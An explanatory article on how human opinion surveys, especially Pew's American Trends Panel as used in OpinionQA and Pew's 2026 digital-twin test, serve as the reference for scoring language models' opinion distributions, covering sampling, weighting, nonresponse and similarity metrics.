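# Choosing and Preparing the Reference Survey for Comparing Language Model Opinions with Human Opinions

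## How a human survey becomes the standard for a model's opinions

An opinion survey estimates what a large group of people thinks by asking a small part of it the same questions. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also put such questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A researcher gives the model a survey question with its answer options, works out how often the model picks each option, and compares the results with the shares of human respondents who chose each one. The human survey in this comparison is the *reference survey*.

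Some people compare a model's opinions with human opinions to learn whose views a widely used chatbot passes on to its users, and others do it to find out whether simulated respondents could replace human ones, which would be far cheaper. Both groups need trustworthy data on what humans think, and they usually take it from a survey that someone else designed for another purpose.

A question about whether men make better business executives than women has no answer key, so nobody can mark a model's answer right or wrong. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) argue that the most a researcher can do is measure how close the model's answers come to those of some group of people. They use "the model's opinions" as shorthand and do not credit models with opinions of their own. In their view, the answers reflect the people who shaped the model,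 including the people who wrote its training text, the workers who rated its replies and its developers. They also point out that no model can match everyone, since one that agreed with Democrats on abortion could not also agree with Republicans. A claim that a model is "representative" therefore needs to specify which people it represents and how their opinions were measured.

### From a population to a percentage

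In January 2026, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked people whether they were satisfied or dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 69% of US adults were dissatisfied. Pew asked a few thousand of the more than 250 million US adults, so it had to make a series of decisions to estimate the national figure, each of which can change the result.

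Pew first had to choose a *target population*, the people the survey is meant to describe, and it chose all US adults. A pollster before an election might have chosen likely voters, who are older on average and may be angrier or more content. US adults are not an obvious standard for a chatbot with users on every continent, but many studies use them because good American data are easy to get.

The researcher next needs a *sampling frame*, which Ripberger, in *Total Survey Error (TSE) and Total Survey Quality (TSQ)*, defines as the list from which the researcher draws the sample. No complete list of US adults exists, so survey organisations use lists of home addresses or telephone numbers. Anyone missing from the list has no chance of selection, however large the sample.

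Researchers then choose people from the frame. In a *probability sample*, the choice is random and the researcher knows each person's chance of selection. Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of people who take surveys regularly, consists of randomly selected adults. In an *opt-in sample*, people sign themselves up, and their chances of selection are unknown. Opt-in samples are quick and cheap, and some model studies use them as the human standard. *Consistently Wrong*, a research centre's blog post (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), describes a study in which Jahn and three co-authors compared 21 synthetic datasets about plant-based meat with three human samples from Prolific, a website where people register to take paid studies. An opt-in sample may well give good answers, but its design offers no way to calculate how far off they are. For a simple random sample, the margin of error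 is easy to calculate. With 6,700 people, a share of 69% has a margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way.

That margin assumes that everyone in the sample answers, and most people do not. *Unit nonresponse* occurs when a selected person never takes the survey. Response rates to telephone polls have fallen to single-digit percentages, according to Mint's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish*, first because caller ID let people ignore unknown numbers and later because distrust discouraged some Americans from taking part. The survey organisation decides how often to call back, what to pay people and when to stop. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 8,512 panel members completed the January survey. The 69% comes from a subsample of 6,700 of them, which Pew used because running one of the AI models for everybody would have cost too much.

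*Item nonresponse* occurs when someone takes part in a survey but gives no usable answer to a particular question, because they say "don't know", refuse or leave it blank. It is often rare, but how often it happens varies by question. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey and 15 attitude questions. Of the 210,000 human answers, 2,366 (1.1%) were unusable. Only 18 people gave no usable answer on political interest, compared with 333 on the effects of immigration. The researcher must then decide whether to count these people in the total. If 69 out of 100 respondents are dissatisfied, 27 are satisfied and 4 skip the question, the dissatisfied share is 69% of everyone, or 72% of those who took a position. Both figures are correct, but the second is easier to compare with the answers of a model that never skips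 a question.

Finally, the respondents rarely look like the population. Older people and graduates, for instance, may answer more readily than others. A *survey weight* is a number for each respondent that sets how much the answer counts, so that someone from a group that is scarce among the respondents counts for more. Santurkar and colleagues write the result for a question as a weighted sum. In slightly different notation, the share of answer $a$ is

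$$R(a)=\sum_{h} w_h\,\mathbf{1}[h\text{ chose }a],\qquad \sum_h w_h = 1,$$

where $h$ runs over respondents, $w_h$ is the weight of respondent $h$, and the bracket equals 1 if that person chose $a$ and 0 otherwise. With equal weights this is a plain head count. Pew calibrates its weights so that the sample lines up with known facts about the population. The shares $R(a)$ over all the answers form the *reference distribution*, and this is what a model study actually uses. By this stage the frame, the refusals and the weights have usually dropped out of sight.

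### The model's half of the comparison

The researcher also needs a distribution for the model, and there are several ways to get one. Santurkar and colleagues read it from *token probabilities*. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible token before producing one. Suppose the options are lettered A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.42 and B 0.18, with the rest spread over other tokens. The researcher discards the rest and rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1, which gives a distribution of 0.70 and 0.30. If a provider does not release these probabilities, the researcher can ask the model the question many times and count the replies.

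A model's first-token probabilities may not match the text it goes on to write, as shown in work reviewed by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues compared eight methods for generating survey responses over 32 million simulated answers and found that the field still had no standard practice.

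Studies of simulated respondents first tell the model whom to answer as. Pew gave each model the characteristics of real panel members, one at a time, and had it answer in their place. In the sample produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 70% were dissatisfied with the country's direction, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Researchers can also ask a model to estimate directly what share of people would give each answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) tried both approaches on questions from Pew's panel. Models trained only to predict text did better at imitating respondents, while versions of the same models with further training generally did better at estimating shares. A poor match with the human survey may therefore come from how the model was asked. To measure how a change of reference survey affects a score, researchers have to keep the model and the way of asking the same.

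### Two ways to score the match

With two distributions in hand, the researcher needs a single number for how similar they are. Two formulas dominate.

The first uses the *1-Wasserstein distance*. Picture each distribution as piles of earth, one pile per answer option, with the options in a row. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. Let the question have $N$ options in order, let $F_M(k)$ be the share of the model's answers that fall on the first $k$ options, and let $F_R(k)$ be the same for the reference distribution. Then

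$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_M(k)-F_R(k)\right|,\qquad \text{score}=1-\frac{W}{N-1}.$$

Dividing by $N-1$, the largest possible distance, keeps each question's score between 0 and 1. Santurkar and colleagues averaged these scores over all questions to get the *representativeness score*, which they used in OpinionQA, their dataset of questions from Pew's panel.

The second formula uses the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, chose for GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset built from two cross-national surveys. It compares the model's distribution $M$ and the reference distribution $R$ with the average of the two, $A=\tfrac12(M+R)$:

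$$\text{score}=1-\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_a M(a)\log_2\frac{M(a)}{A(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a R(a)\log_2\frac{R(a)}{A(a)}}.$$

An option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 to 1. Natural logarithms multiply every distance by about 0.83, so two studies that use the same metric with different bases can report different numbers for the same data.

With only two options, the Wasserstein score is 1 minus the gap between the shares. The table applies both formulas to Pew's question, counting everyone who is not dissatisfied as satisfied, and to a question from Durmus and colleagues about whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The Anthropic model they tested in 2023 gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%.

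| Answer and reference population | Reference share | Model share | Wasserstein score | Jensen-Shannon score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied, US adults (Claude Opus 4.6) | 69% | 70% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dissatisfied, US adults (GPT-5.1) | 69% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Strong economy, US respondents | 41.2% | 1.35% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Strong economy, Turkish respondents | 48.67% | 1.35% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
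| Strong economy, Russian respondents | 83.08% | 1.35% | 0.18 | 0.22 |

In the last three rows, the model's answer stays the same, but its score falls from 0.60 to 0.18 because it is compared with different groups of people. Much smaller shifts in the human data also change the scores. If Pew's weights or its treatment of nonresponse had put the dissatisfied share at 74%, the Wasserstein score would have dropped from 0.99 to 0.96 for Claude and risen from 0.69 to 0.74 for GPT-5.1.

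The two formulas differ most for models that put all their probability on one answer. A gap of 31 points lowers the Wasserstein score by 0.31 wherever it lies. The Jensen-Shannon score falls by 0.42 when the gap is between 69% and 100%, but by 0.27 when it is between 34.5% and 65.5%.

The Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon scores also treat the order of the answers differently. Suppose that every human answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount", one step away, and another always answers "not at all". The Wasserstein score is 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second. The Jensen-Shannon score is 0 for both because its formula ignores the order of the options. For a scale from agreement to disagreement, the Wasserstein score seems the better choice, though it assumes that all the steps are equally wide. That assumption makes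 no sense for options with no natural order, such as a list of the country's most important problems, so Jensen-Shannon is safer there.

A middling score is less impressive than it looks, because a model that split its answers evenly between satisfied and dissatisfied, whatever the question, would get a Wasserstein score of 0.81 on Pew's item and do better than GPT-5.1.

A high score is also not always desirable. Santurkar and colleagues offer their measure as a probe and warn developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, because some groups hold racist views and even an exact match with the US public may be the wrong goal for a given product. A chatbot that matched US respondents perfectly on the democracy question would choose the strong economy in about four conversations out of ten, and there is little reason to want that. Simulated respondents are different because their whole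 purpose is to match human answers.

### Where the human figure can go wrong

The standard way to sort the problems in this chain is the *total survey error* framework. As Suchecki and Florès summarise it, the framework separates errors of representation from errors of measurement. Errors of representation affect who ends up in the data, and come from gaps in the sampling frame, chance in drawing the sample, and nonresponse. Errors of measurement affect what the data record about those people. They arise when a question does not capture the attitude the researcher has in mind, when people answer inaccurately, or when the data are processed incorrectly. The framework also distinguishes systematic bias from variable error, which matters because a larger sample reduces only variable error. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research*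 (2026) uses the framework to weigh the benefits and risks of AI at each stage of a survey.

Errors in how people answer a reference survey may be larger than errors in who answers it, although most arguments about these surveys concern representation. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) checked 18 income and benefit variables in a major US government survey against administrative records. Bias exceeded 40% for nearly half of them, and its main source was respondents who failed to report money they had received. Nonresponse mattered less. This finding may not carry over fully to opinions, because people have reasons to forget or hide a benefit payment that do not apply to their view of the country's direction. Nobody can run the same check on a reference distribution, because no administrative record of opinions exists. Good weights can correct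 some of the errors in who answered, but not the errors that arise when people misread a question.

In 2026 Sen and colleagues adapted the framework to simulated respondents and called it *total simulated survey error*, or TS2E. Suchecki and Florès describe it as a way to trace a simulation stage by stage and attribute error to the design choices at each stage. The test case was vote choice in the 2024 American National Election Studies. Whether the description of each simulated person included attitudes such as party identification and ideology had the strongest and most consistent effect of the design choices.

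Either the model or the survey may have caused a gap between them, and the two frameworks together give a rough way to interpret it. No plausible flaw in Pew's sample would turn a true 100% into 69%, so the GPT-5.1 sample's error comes from the simulation. But Claude's sample differs from the public by only one point, which is within the human survey's margin of error, and slightly different weights could erase or double that difference.

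## OpinionQA: a weighted panel of US adults

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions, from 15 surveys, or *waves*, of Pew's American Trends Panel, dating from April 2017 to July 2021. They chose the panel because it had human answers to many opinion questions and recorded what kind of person gave each answer. The smallest wave, on what America will be like in 2050, had 2,524 respondents, and the largest, on politics, had 10,221.

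Santurkar and colleagues used professional polls for mostly practical reasons. Experts choose the topics, and Pew tests its questions in focus groups and trial interviews, so the wording tends to be clear and neutral. Fixed answer options fit easily into a prompt for a language model. Pew also records each respondent's age, income, religion, party and other traits, which allowed the researchers to calculate a separate reference distribution for each of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and Hindus.

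They edited the questions as little as they could. They rewrote questions that referred back to earlier ones so that each stood alone, and dropped questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. For each question $q$, they computed the weighted sum described earlier, $D(q)=\sum_h w_h F(h,q)$, where $F(h,q)$ is the answer that respondent $h$ chose and $w_h$ is the weight Pew supplies. The sum runs over everyone who took the wave for the public as a whole, or over only a group's members for that group.

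Those weights apply to people, not questions. The representativeness score is a plain average over questions, so a wave with more questions counts for more, regardless of how many people answered it. A summer 2018 wave on gender and leadership has 139 questions and 4,587 respondents, while the July 2021 political wave has 77 questions and 10,221 respondents. The gender and leadership wave therefore counts almost twice as much toward a model's overall score as the political wave.

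Santurkar and colleagues named several limits. The dataset is in English and covers only the United States, whose people differ from those of many other societies. Multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model writes in an open conversation. Survey answers can change with small details of a question, and the panel has had problems with *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that sound respectable. Suppose that 30% of people hold an unpopular view but only 22% admit it to Pew. A model that gave the view a probability of 30% would lose 0.08 from its score on a two-option question, even though it matched the true share.

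### What the nine models scored

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all of them now long out of date. They found that all 60 human groups were closer to the US public in their opinions than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

The comparison slightly favors human groups over models, because each group is part of the public it is compared with. A group that makes up 40% of the population is only 60% as far from the whole population as it is from everyone else. This advantage almost disappears for small groups, though, and even the least typical group was closer to the public than the best model was.

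The table compares OpenAI's Ada, a small model trained only to predict text, with its text-davinci-003, a much larger model trained further with human feedback. Each figure is a model's average score against one group's answers.

| Group | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Family income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
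| Family income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.716 |

People often cite this study for the finding that human feedback made models more liberal. That is fair if it means which group each model matched best. Ada was closest to moderates and to people with low incomes and little schooling, while text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals and to the well-off and well-educated. But text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less closely than ada did, including liberals. It usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and no human group is that unanimous. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of liberal opinion.

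Ada's good scores also call for caution, because the model may have done well mainly by spreading its answers across the options, like the evenly split model that scored 0.81 on Pew's satisfaction question.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's, but the models still matched some groups better than others. A model's leaning also varied by topic. The later OpenAI models were liberal on most subjects but closest to conservatives on religion. Shuffling the answer options lowered scores slightly and left the ranking of models and groups broadly the same.

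### How Pew makes a weight

All these scores depend on the weights $w_h$. Pew started the panel in 2014 and at first recruited people by dialling random telephone numbers. In August 2018 it switched to sending letters to random home addresses from the Postal Service's list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. At each address, Pew invites the adult with the next birthday. Members answer in English or Spanish and receive $5 to $20 per survey, depending on how hard people like them are to reach. In the OpinionQA years, Pew gave a tablet to anyone without internet access.

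Only about 3% of the people Pew Research Center approaches answer a given wave, so the weights have a lot to correct. Pew made the weights for the July 2021 wave in four steps.

1. Each member starts with a base weight that reflects the chance of selection. A person with half the usual chance counts double. In early 2014, for instance, Pew briefly invited only one in four of the people it interviewed who did not use the internet, and under such a rule each person invited has to stand for four.
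2. Pew adjusts the weights of all active members until the panel as a whole matches known facts about the population. This is meant to make up for people who never joined and for those who left. Of the 26,252 people who had ever joined, 11,692 were still active in July 2021.
3. Pew then takes the members who completed the wave and adjusts their weights to the same facts again, since about one in eight of those invited did not finish. When it invites only part of the panel, it first corrects for each member's chance of an invitation.
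4. Finally, it trims the most extreme weights, typically at about the 1st and 99th percentiles. Otherwise a few people with enormous weights could swing a result. Trimming makes the estimates steadier, but the sample then matches the population slightly less well.

The adjusting in steps 2 and 3 usually works by *raking*. The researcher takes one characteristic at a time and multiplies each person's weight by a correction:

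$$w_h\;\leftarrow\; w_h\times\frac{\text{population share of }h\text{'s category}}{\text{current weighted share of }h\text{'s category}}.$$

*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) illustrates raking with a sample that should be 48% male and 52% female, with 40% who have a high school education or less, 31% with some college and 29% college graduates. The researcher first corrects the balance of men and women, then the balance of education. The second correction may upset the first, so the researcher repeats the cycle until both match the targets. Raking needs only the totals for each characteristic, not for combinations such as young male graduates in the Midwest.

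### Which facts to match

Pew changed the characteristics it used for raking during the OpinionQA years. According to Pew Research Center's *America's Complex Relationship With Guns*, the weights for spring 2017 matched the population on gender, age, education, race, Hispanic origin, region, population density, telephone service, volunteering, party and internet access. The panel's Hispanic members were mostly born in the United States and spoke English, according to the report. By July 2021, Pew had added religion, voter registration, years lived in the United States, and whether Hispanic and Asian American respondents were born there.

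OpinionQA's human reference sample therefore differs between waves. The first six waves contain only panel members whom Pew recruited by telephone, and the later waves also include members recruited by post.

Mercer and colleagues tested how much the choice of weighting variables matters. They weighted more than 30,000 interviews from three commercial opt-in panels in 2016 in many different ways, then compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. Before weighting, the estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting on basic demographics plus four political characteristics (party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity) removed 1.4 points more of this error than weighting on demographics alone. More elaborate statistical methods never removed more than 0.3 points beyond what raking did.

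The benefit was largest on political benchmarks. On questions about political engagement, the average error fell from 22.3 percentage points to 19.4 with demographic weights and to 10.6 with political characteristics added. On personal finance, the extra characteristics made the estimates slightly worse. They also lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, from 51% to 46%. On a two-option question, a shift of that size can change a model's Wasserstein score by 0.05.

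Even the best procedure left an average error of about 6 points, and increasing the sample from 2,000 interviews to 8,000 hardly reduced it. These were opt-in samples, so the size of the errors does not carry over to Pew's panel, which starts from random selection. The lesson about choosing characteristics probably still applies. Weighting can correct for education only if the researcher knows each respondent's education, and it can correct the estimate of an opinion only to the extent that the opinion is correlated with the characteristics used for weighting.

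The population figures can also be out of date. Those described in Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, which covers a later 2021 survey, dated from before the pandemic. Pew worried that party loyalties and volunteering had changed since then, so for those two it used panel members' answers from 2020.

By June 2026, Pew Research Center was also matching the panel to official vote shares from the 2024 presidential election and using a national voter file to check whether members who said they had voted did so. A new reference built from Pew's current waves therefore has a stronger political correction than OpinionQA.

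### The same model with and without weights

A small invented example shows how the weights reach the score. Suppose that 60% of a sample of 1,000 people are graduates, compared with 40% of the population. A policy has the support of 70% of graduates and 40% of everyone else. In the raw sample, support is

$$0.6\times 0.70+0.4\times 0.40=0.58.$$

To match the population, each graduate gets a weight of $0.4/0.6\approx 0.67$ and each non-graduate a weight of $0.6/0.4=1.5$. Weighted support is

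$$0.4\times 0.70+0.6\times 0.40=0.52.$$

A model that supports the policy with a probability of 70% scores 0.88 against the first figure and 0.82 against the second.

Weighting can also raise a score. A second model, at 42%, scores 0.84 without weights and 0.90 with them. A researcher who ignored the weights would wrongly conclude that the first model was the more representative of the two. This matters for studies of chatbots because some models resemble graduates, and an uncorrected sample with too many graduates makes those models look more like the public than they are. If graduates and non-graduates held the same view, the weights would not change the estimate.

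The correction costs some precision, because unequal weights make the result depend more heavily on fewer people. Survey researchers express the loss as an *effective sample size*, the size of an unweighted random sample that would be equally precise. The usual approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_h w_h\right)^2}{\sum_h w_h^2}=\frac{1000^2}{600\times 0.67^2+400\times 1.5^2}\approx 857.$$

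Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 857. This raises the margin of error from 3.1 to 3.3 points, a small increase compared with the 6-point error that weighting removes.

Real weights vary much more than these. Pew's published margins of error account for weighting, so the effective sample size can be estimated from them, though only roughly because Pew rounds the margins. The 3,930 people who answered both spring 2017 waves give a margin of 2.8 points, equivalent to about 1,200 people in a simple random sample. The 10,221 respondents in July 2021 give a margin of 1.5 points, equivalent to about 4,300 people. The June 2026 wave had only 3,488 respondents, but its effective sample size was around 3,000 because Pew had selected most of the sample to resemble the population, so it needed less weighting.

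### Mormons, Hindus and other small groups

An effective size of 4,300 is very good for a reference that represents the whole public. But OpinionQA uses the same weights for each of its 60 groups, and some groups are tiny. A religion with 1% of the respondents would have about 100 people in the July 2021 wave and 25 in the smallest wave. If weighting reduced the group's effective size by the same proportion as the whole sample's, those 100 people would have an effective size of 42 and a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Larger groups can have wide margins too. Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, sorted the panel into nine political types, and the smallest, with 571 respondents, had a margin of 5.4 points.

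Chance error in a small group's reference tends to lower the score of a good model. If 50% of a group would truly answer yes to a yes-or-no question and the effective sample is 42, the survey figure will be off by about 6 percentage points on average. A model that matches the group's true opinion exactly will then score about 0.94 instead of 1. Averaging over many questions does not bring the score back to 1, because errors in either direction lower it.

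When a model's opinions are far from a group's, sampling error raises the model's score about as often as it reduces it. The 2023 models were mostly far from the groups, so chance probably explains only part of their low scores for small religions. Ada scored 0.789 for Hindus and 0.783 for Buddhists, compared with 0.820 for Protestants. It also scored 0.784 for atheists, a bigger group in the United States than either Hindus or Buddhists. Santurkar and colleagues listed Mormons, widowed people and people aged 65 and over among those whom every model represented poorly. The finding about older people is the most secure of these, because every wave includes many of them.

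Even in a larger sample, the Mormons in the panel might not resemble Mormons in general. Pew's weights make the whole sample resemble the country and, now that religion is one of the weighting variables, keep broad religious groups at about the right size. They are not designed to correct the mix of people within each group.

To extend the invented example, suppose that 40% of a small religion's members are graduates, as in the whole population, but 80% of its members in the sample are. The national weights reduce the graduates' share only to 64%. If graduates and non-graduates in this religion hold the same views as those in the whole population, the estimate of support is 59%, but true support is 52%.

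National weights can also bias the estimate for a group that the sample already represents accurately. Suppose 80% of a religion's members are graduates, both in reality and in the sample. The weights again cut the share to 64%, which lowers the estimate of support from a correct 64% to 59%. The weights give the right estimate for a group only if the sample over-represents graduates in that group to the same degree as in the country as a whole. Checking this requires separate data about the group.

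People who speak neither English nor Spanish cannot take part, and weighting cannot replace their missing answers. This could matter for religions with many recent immigrants, since the members who do answer may have lived in the country longer and hold different opinions than those who cannot.

Interviewing more people makes estimates more precise, and Pew has done this for some groups. It recruited extra Asian adults in 2023 and, in June 2026, invited every non-Hispanic Asian member of the panel, then weighted them back to their share of the population. OpinionQA predates both. Anyone who reports a model's score for Hindus or Mormons should at least give the number of people behind the reference, and a gap of one or two hundredths between two small religious groups is not worth interpreting.

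### Opinions from 2017 to 2021 in 2026

OpinionQA is still widely used. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) used 500 contentious questions from it and cites five other recent studies that rely on the dataset. *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations* (2025) sampled 500 respondents from the July 2021 wave as its human standard. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applied the dataset to reward models, which grade a chatbot's replies during training.

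Thirteen of OpinionQA's 15 waves, which contain nearly nine in ten of its questions, date from 2019 or earlier. In November 2025, Pew repeated many of its old questions to 10,357 panel members, and Kiley and colleagues published the results beside the earlier ones. The last column of the table gives the score that a perfect copy of the earlier public would get against the public of November 2025. The calculation leaves out people who gave no answer and puts answers such as "about the right amount" in the middle of the scale.

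| Answer | Earlier share | November 2025 | Score of the earlier public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman | 54% (September 2017) | 67% | 0.87 |
| Convicted criminals spend too much time in prison | 28% (July 2021) | 17% | 0.90 |
| Violent crime is a very big problem | 61% (July 2021) | 44% | 0.93 |
| Government should give more help to people in need | 38% (July 2021) | 45% | 0.93 |
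| Legal immigration should stay at about the same level | 44% (July 2021) | 45% | 0.99 |
| Religion should stay separate from government policy | 72% (July 2021) | 71% | 1.00 |

Pew changed the wording of the first question in November 2025, replacing "sex assigned at birth" with "sex at birth". The new wording does not explain the shift, because the share had already reached 67% in February 2025, before the change.

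The published results include 19 questions that Pew asked in both July 2021 and November 2025. On average over these questions, the 2021 public scores 0.96 against the 2025 public. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so a model's distances to the two publics can differ by no more than the distance between those publics. Replacing the 2021 reference with the 2025 one could therefore raise or lower a model's average score on these 19 questions by at most 0.04.

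Such a change would not eliminate a gap of more than 0.1, like the one between ada and text-davinci-003 for moderates, but it might eliminate a gap of 0.01 between two similar models. However, the limit covers only four years and one wave, and most of OpinionQA is older. The first row of the table suggests that answers to some of the 2017 questions have changed more.

An old reference survey may also score newer models unfairly. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with successive waves of survey data from many countries and found that they matched the latest wave best. One suggested explanation is that the people who rate models' replies during training hold contemporary views. If models also match recent American opinion best, a researcher who compares them with an old survey could mistake a change in public opinion for a bias in the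 models.

Telling the model to answer as if it were 2019 is not a dependable fix. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested whether six models could reproduce a country's answers to the same question in different years, and naming the year did not reliably help. The models' predictions varied little from year to year. Where opinion had shifted strongly, they predicted the direction of the shift better than its size.

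OpinionQA is still useful as a fixed reference for comparing a new model with the 2023 results, or for testing two ways of prompting the same model. It is a poor basis for saying that a 2026 chatbot's opinions differ from those of Americans today. Where Pew has repeated a question, researchers can use the newer answers.

Some questions are now ambiguous, which new data cannot fix. One asks what has changed "since President Trump was elected". Respondents in 2019 would have taken this to mean the 2016 election, but a model in 2026 may answer about the 2024 election instead.

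## Pew's 2026 test of simulated respondents: what nonresponse does to the reference

Santurkar and colleagues used Pew's panel to judge language models. In September 2026, Pew Research Center published its own test of whether simulated respondents could stand in for the panel's real members. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* reports an average gap of 12.4 percentage points between simulated and human answers over nearly 300 questions. The gap exceeded 15 points on about 28% of the questions.

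### A twin for every respondent

Pew Research Center took three panel waves from early 2026 and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each survey in place of the people who had taken it. The model simulated one "digital twin" per person, with 6,700 twins for January, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April. Pew gave it detailed information about each person, including age, income, county, religious attendance, party and past votes, along with their answers to 71 questions from the 2025 survey used for Kiley and colleagues' nine political types. It also supplied some observations about each person that GPT-5.1 had written in the role of a social scientist. The model then answered one question at a time, with its earlier answers in view and the options in the order the real person had seen. The test was generous, because anyone hoping to replace a survey with a simulation would rarely know this much about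 each person.

The *average absolute error* measures the gap. An earlier Pew study, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023), defines it as the absolute difference in percentage points, averaged first over a question's answer options and then over the questions. On abortion, 23% of people said it should be legal in all cases, 37% legal in most, 28% illegal in most and 11% illegal in all. The twins' shares were 13%, 49%, 37% and 0%. The differences are 10, 12, 9 and 11 points, so the average for this question is 10.5 points. The Wasserstein score for the same answers is 0.92.

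Pew Research Center also built twins with GPT-5.1 for the January wave. On abortion, their average error was slightly smaller, at 10 points, but their Wasserstein score was slightly lower, at 0.91. The two measures rank the twins differently because average absolute error, like the Jensen-Shannon score, ignores the order of the options. The GPT-5.1 twins also got the majority wrong, with 53% opposing legal abortion compared with 39% of people.

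The table gives the average absolute error of the Claude twins, in percentage points, for each wave. Republicans and Democrats include people who lean towards the party.

| Wave | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 11.3 | 15.1 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| March | 14.7 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 14.1 | 16.8 | 18.5 | 16.1 |
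| April | 11.2 | 16.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| Average | 12.4 | 16.1 | 13.6 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 13.5 |

The error for all adults can be smaller than the error for one party because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. One question asked whether the United States was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in its conflict with Iran. Pew Research Center reports that the twins overstated agreement by 29 points among Republicans and understated it by 9 points among Democrats, while the national figure was off by 10 points.

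Part of the higher error for Black adults may be due to chance, because noise in the human figures adds to the measured error. Pew Research Center lists a margin of error of 4.7 points for the 830 Black respondents in the full January wave, compared with 1.7 points for White respondents. Sample size cannot explain the difference in error between the parties, which had similar numbers of respondents. That difference disappeared in the March wave, so it may depend on the topics.

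The twins were also far more uniform than people. Pew Research Center found that 47% of the questions had at least one option that no twin chose, which never happened among the human respondents. Asked whether the United States or China benefits more from their trade, 98% of the twins said China. Among people, 42% said China, 10% said the United States, 24% said both equally and 19% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure would raise the human share for China to a little over half, still more than 40 points below the twins. Across all the opinion questions that offered "not sure", Pew found that people chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%.

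The twins' answers also failed to reflect a change in real opinion. Approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April among people but stayed at 46% among the twins. In April, the twins' approval figure was close to the real one for Democrats but 19 points too high for Republicans.

### The same weights on both sides

Pew gave every twin the survey weight of its human counterpart. Let $y_h$ equal 1 if person $h$ chose a given answer and 0 otherwise, and let $t_h$ be the same for that person's twin. The gap for the answer is then

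$$G=\sum_h w_h t_h-\sum_h w_h y_h=\sum_h w_h\,(t_h-y_h).$$

Only pairs whose answers differ contribute to $G$. A simulated sample built from scratch could differ from the human result because the model answers badly or because the sample has the wrong mix of people, such as too many graduates. Pew's design rules out the second explanation, since both samples have the same mix of people.

To interpret $G$ as the model's error about the American public, a researcher must also assume that the weighted human answers describe that public. Nothing in the design tests this assumption. Suppose that 40% of the public follows politics closely, but 46% of the weighted panel does, because people who join panels are unusually engaged. The twins' profiles include volunteering, turnout and dozens of attitudes, so the twins' figure may well be 46% too. $G$ would then be zero even though both samples overstate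 the public's figure by 6 points.

### From 87% to 3%

The twins are copies of people who answered. Pew could not build twins of people who never joined, because it has no profiles of them.

The response rates for single waves look excellent. The January wave had a rate of 92%, helped by the fact that Pew invited only people who had completed an earlier wave. Pew Research Center gives 87% for March, and in April 5,103 of the 5,898 people invited took part, or 86.5%. These *survey-level* rates count only people who were already in the panel. The *cumulative* rate includes every earlier stage. For the March wave it is

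$$0.12\times 0.74\times 0.40\times 0.87\approx 0.03.$$

Only 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed. By March, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 87% of the active members invited took the wave. Almost all the loss happens before the wave begins, so the wave's own response rate has little effect on the cumulative rate. Another wave in early April had a 95% response rate, and its cumulative rate was still 3%. Mercer and Lau mention that Pew retires some members from groups that the panel over-represents, so not all of the missing 97% refused.

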